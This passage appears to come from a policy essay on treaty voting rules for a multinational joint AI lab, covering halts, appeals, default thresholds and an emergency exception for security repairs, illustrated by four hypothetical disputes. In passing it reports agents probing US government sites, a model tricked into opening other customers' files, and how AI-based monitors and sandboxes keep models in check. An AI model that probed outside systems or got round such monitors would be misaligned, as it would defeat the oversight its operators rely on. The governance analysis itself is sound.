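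Suspension can let a disputed activity continue for months, as a dispute between India and Pakistan shows. In February 1971 India banned Pakistani aircraft from its airspace after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore. Pakistan complained to the Council. India argued that the Council had no jurisdiction, and when the Council rejected that argument in July, India appealed to the International Court of Justice. The ban was still in place when the Court upheld the Council's jurisdiction in August 1972, almost a year after India filed the appeal.

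Suspending a ruling restores whatever arrangement existed before it, so the disputed activity may continue. In this case, that favoured the government that had appealed. A joint lab's managers could try something similar by arguing that the technical body had no authority to hear B's complaint. The interim status should therefore last through disputes about jurisdiction as well as the label.

The best rule for the lab is to keep a ruling in force during an appeal if it classifies the activity as a deployment, and to suspend it if it classifies the activity as ordinary. Suspending those rulings could be expensive. With ten days to file an appeal and another fourteen for the council to vote, harmless experiments would wait about 17 working days after being ruled ordinary. At the earlier figure of $200,000 a day, that delay would cost $3.4 million.

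Limited experiments are easier to justify at this point than at the start of a dispute, because seven of nine experts have examined the evidence and found the work ordinary. The treaty could let the experiments continue in the sandbox, within the compute cap, until the council votes. It should not allow the lab to release weights or connect a model to outside systems before the vote.

### Why protective acts need an exception

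A strict interim stop can make the lab less safe. Suppose an engineer finds a gap in the sandbox's network controls while the council is arguing about the experiments. Closing the gap may mean changing the model's permissions, briefly turning off a monitoring tool, or running the model to test the repair. The stricter rule could require 67 votes for each of these steps.

Moving the weights to another building during a fire or an attempted theft poses the same problem, because a copy made to protect them looks much like a copy made to steal them. Even shutting down a faulty model can remove a safeguard, if the lab uses that model to monitor others.

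These conflicts will probably become more common as labs rely on AI for their own security. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Its monitoring already uses automated investigators and takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it checks. A halt on "all use of models" would turn off the monitors too. OpenAI also tests its sandboxes by having its strongest models attack them. If a lab halted those models and required a successful sandbox test before resuming, it would need an exception to run the test.

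When OpenAI restored work after the July attack, it gave safety and alignment jobs priority in moving to the new secure systems. A joint lab shouldn't turn this priority into a general exemption for "safety research". Almost any experiment on an unreleased model can teach researchers something about safety, so managers could describe most disputed work that way.

A closed list is harder to stretch:

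| Protective act | What the exception allows | What it doesn't allow |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a security flaw | The smallest change that closes the gap, and tests of that change in a sandbox | General searches for other flaws, or permissions that outlast the repair |
| Shut down a faulty model | Ending its jobs and access, and switching to a monitor already approved as a backup | Deleting weights or logs, or installing a newer model |
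| Move weights to safety | An encrypted transfer to a site named in the treaty | Running the model there, or giving one member all the decryption keys |
| Keep monitoring active | Continued use of the approved monitoring models | Retraining them or giving them other tasks |

No list can anticipate every emergency, but this one has to cover only acts that run, change or move something, since stopping a machine needs the exception only if the stop removes a safeguard. The hard case is an unforeseen attack that the lab could repel only by using a halted model in a new way. The council could hold an emergency vote within a few hours, with the usual 67 votes required, but that might be too slow. The drafters have to accept some risk, because an exception for "any necessary measure" would let the managers decide what was necessary.

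The exception should also require two people, such as the head of security and a duty officer from a different member country. They should notify every member within an hour of acting. Their authority could last 72 hours, which is long enough for most urgent repairs but too short for a research project. Continuing past 72 hours would require the votes the activity normally needs. The managers shouldn't be able to restart the 72 hours by describing the same repair as a new one.

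Within a week, the two officials should send the technical body and all members a report stating the threat, the item on the list, the commands they ran and any copies they made. The technical body can check the report against the logs and ask whether the act would have been worth doing even if the disputed experiments never resumed. A repair to the sandbox passes this test because it protects the rest of the lab. If a supposed repair only helps the experiments run faster, it fails, and the lab should reverse the change and keep any results out of use until the council has voted.

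## Four disputed cases worked through under each arrangement

To see how often the choice between a register, a technical body, an appeal and a default changes the result, a drafter can take a few disputes, hold each government's votes constant, and change only the procedure.

### The cases and the procedures

The example lab's members disagree about four proposals:

1. The managers want an unreleased model to run the lab's own experiments. A and C are in favour (55 votes). The plan takes 51 votes if it is an ordinary decision and 67 if it is a deployment.
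2. The council has halted work on a model, and staff want to finish a safety evaluation that includes a little fine-tuning. A and B are in favour (60 votes). This takes 51 votes if the halt doesn't cover the evaluation and 67 if it does.
3. During another halt, customers discover that a model already in service can be tricked into opening other customers' files. Engineers want to fix the settings of the model's file-reading tool. A and B are in favour (60 votes), but the other members suspect an excuse to restart work. The thresholds are the same as in case 2.
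4. B and C (35 votes) move to cut outside access to a released model. The motion takes 34 votes if it is a halt motion. A, D, E and F say that it reverses a deployment and therefore takes 67.

Each case goes through five procedures:

- **Register alone.** If an entry covers the dispute, it sets the threshold. If no entry does, the council chooses the threshold by simple majority.
- **Technical body, final.** The experts choose the threshold and nobody can appeal.
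- **Technical body with a majority appeal.** The council can overturn the experts with 51 votes.
- **Higher threshold in doubt.** The higher number applies unless 67 votes choose the lower one.
- **Two-way default.** Disputed activities need the higher number and disputed motions to stop something need the lower one, unless 67 votes choose otherwise. Protective acts are exempt.

The last two have no technical body here, which makes it easier to see what the default does by itself.

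The simple majority for gaps in the register is a guess about what a council would do if its treaty had no rule for them. The original seabed treaty had one. Under the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, if neither the treaty nor the authority's rules specify the majority a question needs, the Council chooses one by consensus, in advance if possible. If a joint lab used this rule, a single objection would leave the question with no threshold, so its treaty would still need a default.

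In these examples, every member votes and supports the label that helps its side. The council, not the managers, makes the ordinary decisions. New work waits for the final answer, and in case 4 outside access stays open until the council votes.

All the durations are assumptions. Looking up a register entry takes one working day, a council vote takes ten, and an expert ruling takes 13. Members have seven working days to file an appeal. For comparison, MIRI's draft requires a government that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit of ten seemed too slow for AI, and they suspect that even five may be too many.

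The seabed treaty is among the slower arrangements. If a proposal needed consensus, the Council's president had 14 days to find out whether anyone objected and three more to convene a conciliation committee, which then had 14 days to report. The process could take up to 31 days and still end without agreement. The 1994 agreement, reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, normally gives the Council 60 days to act on a recommended mining plan, but the Council can extend that period.

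### The results

In the table, "yes" means the proposal succeeds, so in case 4 it means outsiders lose access. The numbers are the votes in favour and the votes needed.

| Procedure | Who sets the threshold | 1: Experiments | 2: Evaluation | 3: Urgent fix | 4: Cut access | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register, entry gives the lower number | Members who agreed the entry | Yes (55, needs 51) | Yes (60, needs 51) | Yes (60, needs 51) | Yes (35, needs 34) | 11 |
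| Register, entry gives the higher number | Members who agreed the entry | No (55, needs 67) | No (60, needs 67) | No (60, needs 67) | No (35, needs 67) | 11 |
| Register, no entry | Council majority | Yes (55, needs 51) | Yes (60, needs 51) | Yes (60, needs 51) | No (35, needs 67) | 11 |
| Technical body, final, lower number | Experts | Yes (55, needs 51) | Yes (60, needs 51) | Yes (60, needs 51) | Yes (35, needs 34) | 23 |
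| Technical body, final, higher number | Experts | No (55, needs 67) | No (60, needs 67) | No (60, needs 67) | No (35, needs 67) | 23 |
| Technical body with a majority appeal, either ruling | Council majority | Yes (55, needs 51) | Yes (60, needs 51) | Yes (60, needs 51) | No (35, needs 67) | 30 |
| Higher threshold in doubt | Treaty | No (55, needs 67) | No (60, needs 67) | No (60, needs 67) | No (35, needs 67) | 10 |
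| Two-way default | Treaty | No (55, needs 67) | No (60, needs 67) | Yes (two officials, no vote) | Yes (35, needs 34) | 10, or a few hours in case 3 |

A majority appeal produces the same four results as a register with no entry. The appeal takes 19 more working days and produces an expert report, but 51 votes still decide which threshold applies, so the report affects the result only if it changes a delegate's vote.

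Opponents of the first three proposals have 45, 40 and 40 votes, so after losing they could still move to halt the work. In case 1 that vote would take another ten working days. By then the experiments would have used about 16% of their 20,000 GPU-hours, if use were spread evenly over 90 days. The evaluation and the fix would probably be finished. If a simple majority can classify motions, the winning side can also decide that the new motion isn't a halt.

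### The experiments pass on appeal

Suppose all nine experts rule that the experiments in case 1 are a deployment. A and C appeal, overturn the ruling with their 55 votes, and then approve the experiments with the same 55. If the experts had called the experiments ordinary, the other four members would have appealed with 45 votes and lost, so 51 votes are effectively enough to approve the experiments whichever way the experts rule.

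Under either default, A and C are 12 votes short of the 67 they need to call the experiments ordinary. They would need the same 67 to approve them as a deployment, so relabelling the experiments doesn't help them.

Whether this result is right depends on how risky internal use is. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning runs for its frontier models. It considered these its highest-risk workloads because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. B's claim that the experiments are a deployment is therefore at least arguable.

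However, when OpenAI allowed staff limited use of a model, it also learned of failures that its tests had missed, which supports A and C. A rule that blocks all internal use can delay such discoveries. A and C could offer a smaller trial in a sandbox, but under a strict default the trial would still need 67 votes unless the register already listed such trials as ordinary.

### Cutting access to a released model

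The two defaults give different results in Case 4. If the higher threshold applies when it is unclear which vote to use, B and C need 67 votes to withdraw the model. Access would continue even if members with 66 votes wanted to end it. Releasing the model also took 67 votes, so a rule meant to make releases difficult would then keep the model available after most members had come to regret releasing it.

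Under the two-way default, the motion needs only 34 votes because it can arguably be called a halt motion, and B and C have 35. A, D, E and F have 65 votes, two short of the number needed to override the label, so the motion passes and outsiders lose access.

Restoring access takes 67 votes, so B and C can keep the model offline for as long as they like. This could do a lot of damage if hospitals or businesses depend on the model. If a wrongful cut-off would do as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the low threshold is worthwhile under the break-even formula for strict defaults only when the motion is more likely than not to be a halt motion. For experiments, a 5% chance was enough because stopping does much less harm than an incident.

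Under Forethought's plan, countries outside the project that agree not to train frontier models get cheap, restricted access to the project's models in return. If a third of the votes could end that access, those countries would have less reason to keep the agreement. A joint lab could reduce this problem by voting in advance, with 67 votes, to list in its register a few essential users who would keep their access during a dispute.

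Forethought's draft treaty doesn't settle case 4 for its own project. Its list of major decisions includes "when to deploy a model" but not withdrawing one, so the United States could apparently switch off a released model with its simple majority. However, the list also includes deciding whether a non-member is in good standing. If the United States cut off only one country, that country's allies could argue that this was a decision about the country's standing and needed a two-thirds majority.

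### What the strict default costs in case 2

The evaluation in case 2 has 60 votes and is probably harmless, but it fails under both defaults. The exception for protective acts doesn't cover safety research in general or retraining a model.

The delay can also prolong the halt. If C, D, E and F want evidence that the model is safe before they vote to resume work, they may have blocked the test that would have supplied it. When OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026, it continued smaller training runs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards before going ahead. If the halt had covered those too, the company would have had much less evidence for deciding whether to restart. At the earlier figure of $200,000 per working day, a halt that lasts 20 working days longer for lack of test results costs $4 million.

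Disputes like this will probably recur. OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September, with no restart date. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

One way to settle case 2 in advance is to adopt the definition of a training run in MIRI's draft, which explicitly includes fine-tuning. A halt on "training runs" would then cover the evaluation. But the draft also lets developers do runs below 10²² operations without approval. According to Scher and colleagues, a run of that size would take about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. If the evaluation needs 100 GPU-hours of fine-tuning on those chips, it uses at most 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 4% of the limit.

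A joint lab could add a similar allowance to its register before any halt begins, when members don't know whose project it will help. The allowance shouldn't depend on size alone, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety training. Staff should also have to keep the altered copy in a sandbox and delete it after the test. With an entry like this, A and B would need 51 votes and could finish the evaluation.

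If the halt is worded to cover only training, staff can immediately run the tests that leave the model's weights unchanged, and only the fine-tuning has to wait. An engineer can confirm that the weights haven't changed by checking the file's hash.

Adding a technical body to the two-way default would give A and B another option. If seven of the nine experts agreed that the halt didn't cover the evaluation, 60 votes would be enough, and the whole process would take about 23 working days. It would also let seven experts open the way for the experiments in case 1.

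### Why the urgent fix needs an exception

Without the exception for protective acts, case 3 would end like case 2. The fix would need 67 votes and has only 60, so four governments that didn't trust the engineers could block it, and strangers could keep opening customers' files. An emergency council meeting wouldn't help, since A and B would still be seven votes short.

Speed matters under the procedures that allow the fix. A majority appeal gives A and B the result they want, but only after 30 working days. Even when the register lists security repairs as ordinary decisions, approving one takes 11 working days if the council has to vote on each repair.

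Under the two-way default, two officials from different countries can authorise the repair within hours. The repaired settings can stay in place after the officials' 72-hour authority ends, but any further work on the model needs 67 votes.

MIRI's draft takes a similar approach to moving AI chips. A government must normally give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval before moving any. In an emergency, it can move them for safety or security reasons and report the transfer as soon as practicable. The technical body then verifies that the transfer took place as reported.

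Drafters should expect models to remain in service during halts. OpenAI put a new model online four days after announcing its September 2026 pause, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). A company that pauses research while serving customers still has to repair what those customers use, and a joint lab would have to do the same.

The result in case 3 depends on the kind of repair. Changing a tool's settings is a small step that engineers can easily reverse. If only retraining could fix the flaw, the officials might argue that retraining was the smallest change that would work, but the lab would then be producing a new model version during a halt. The treaty should therefore exclude retraining from the exception. Engineers could still turn off the file tool at once. The proposal to retrain would go to the council and fail with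 60 votes, as the evaluation did.

### Changing one number

The next table keeps the two-way default and changes only the number of votes needed to override it:

| Votes needed to override | 1: Experiments | 2: Evaluation | 3: Urgent fix | 4: Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Cut |
| 65 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Stays open |
| 60 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Stays open |
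| 55 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Stays open |

The outcome of case 4 is the most sensitive to the override threshold. Lowering the threshold from 67 to 65, even as a small concession, would give the other members just enough votes to decide that B and C's motion isn't a halt. B and C would then lose the power to stop any activity whose classification the others could dispute.

An override threshold of 67 protects every halt motion that has the required 34 votes, because at most 66 votes can oppose it. In this lab, any threshold from 66 to 70 gives the same results, because all the members' votes are multiples of five and the smallest group with more than 65 votes has 70. Real voting weights will be less regular, so drafters should list the possible coalitions before they choose a threshold.

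Given the same numbers, whether an appeal can succeed depends on its threshold. If it takes 67 votes to overturn the technical body's ruling, no group in these four cases can do so, and the ruling is effectively final. At 65, the council can overturn it only in case 4. At 60, it can also do so in cases 2 and 3, and at 55 in all four.

Changing one member's vote has less regular effects. With the override back at 67, these changes would reverse the results of the two-way default:

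| Case | Result | Which member could reverse it by changing sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Experiments | Blocked | B, by joining A and C (75 votes) |
| 2: Evaluation | Blocked | C (75 votes), or D or E (70 votes), by joining A and B |
| 3: Urgent fix | Allowed | None, because there is no vote |
| 4: Outside access | Cut | B or C, by dropping the motion |

The experiments are well short of approval, but the evaluation needs the support of only one more medium-sized member. A and B might win over D by promising to delete the fine-tuned copy. F's support would bring them only to 65, which isn't enough.

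The results of a majority appeal also depend on whether delegates ignore the experts. In case 1, C might support the experiments but accept a ruling that they are a deployment. A would then have only 40 votes to overturn the ruling, and the experiments would need 67 votes. In case 4, a ruling that the motion is a halt would stand if A accepted it, or if any two of D, E and F did. If D and F accepted it, for example, A and E would have 50 votes, one too few to overturn it, and B and C could cut off access with 35 votes.
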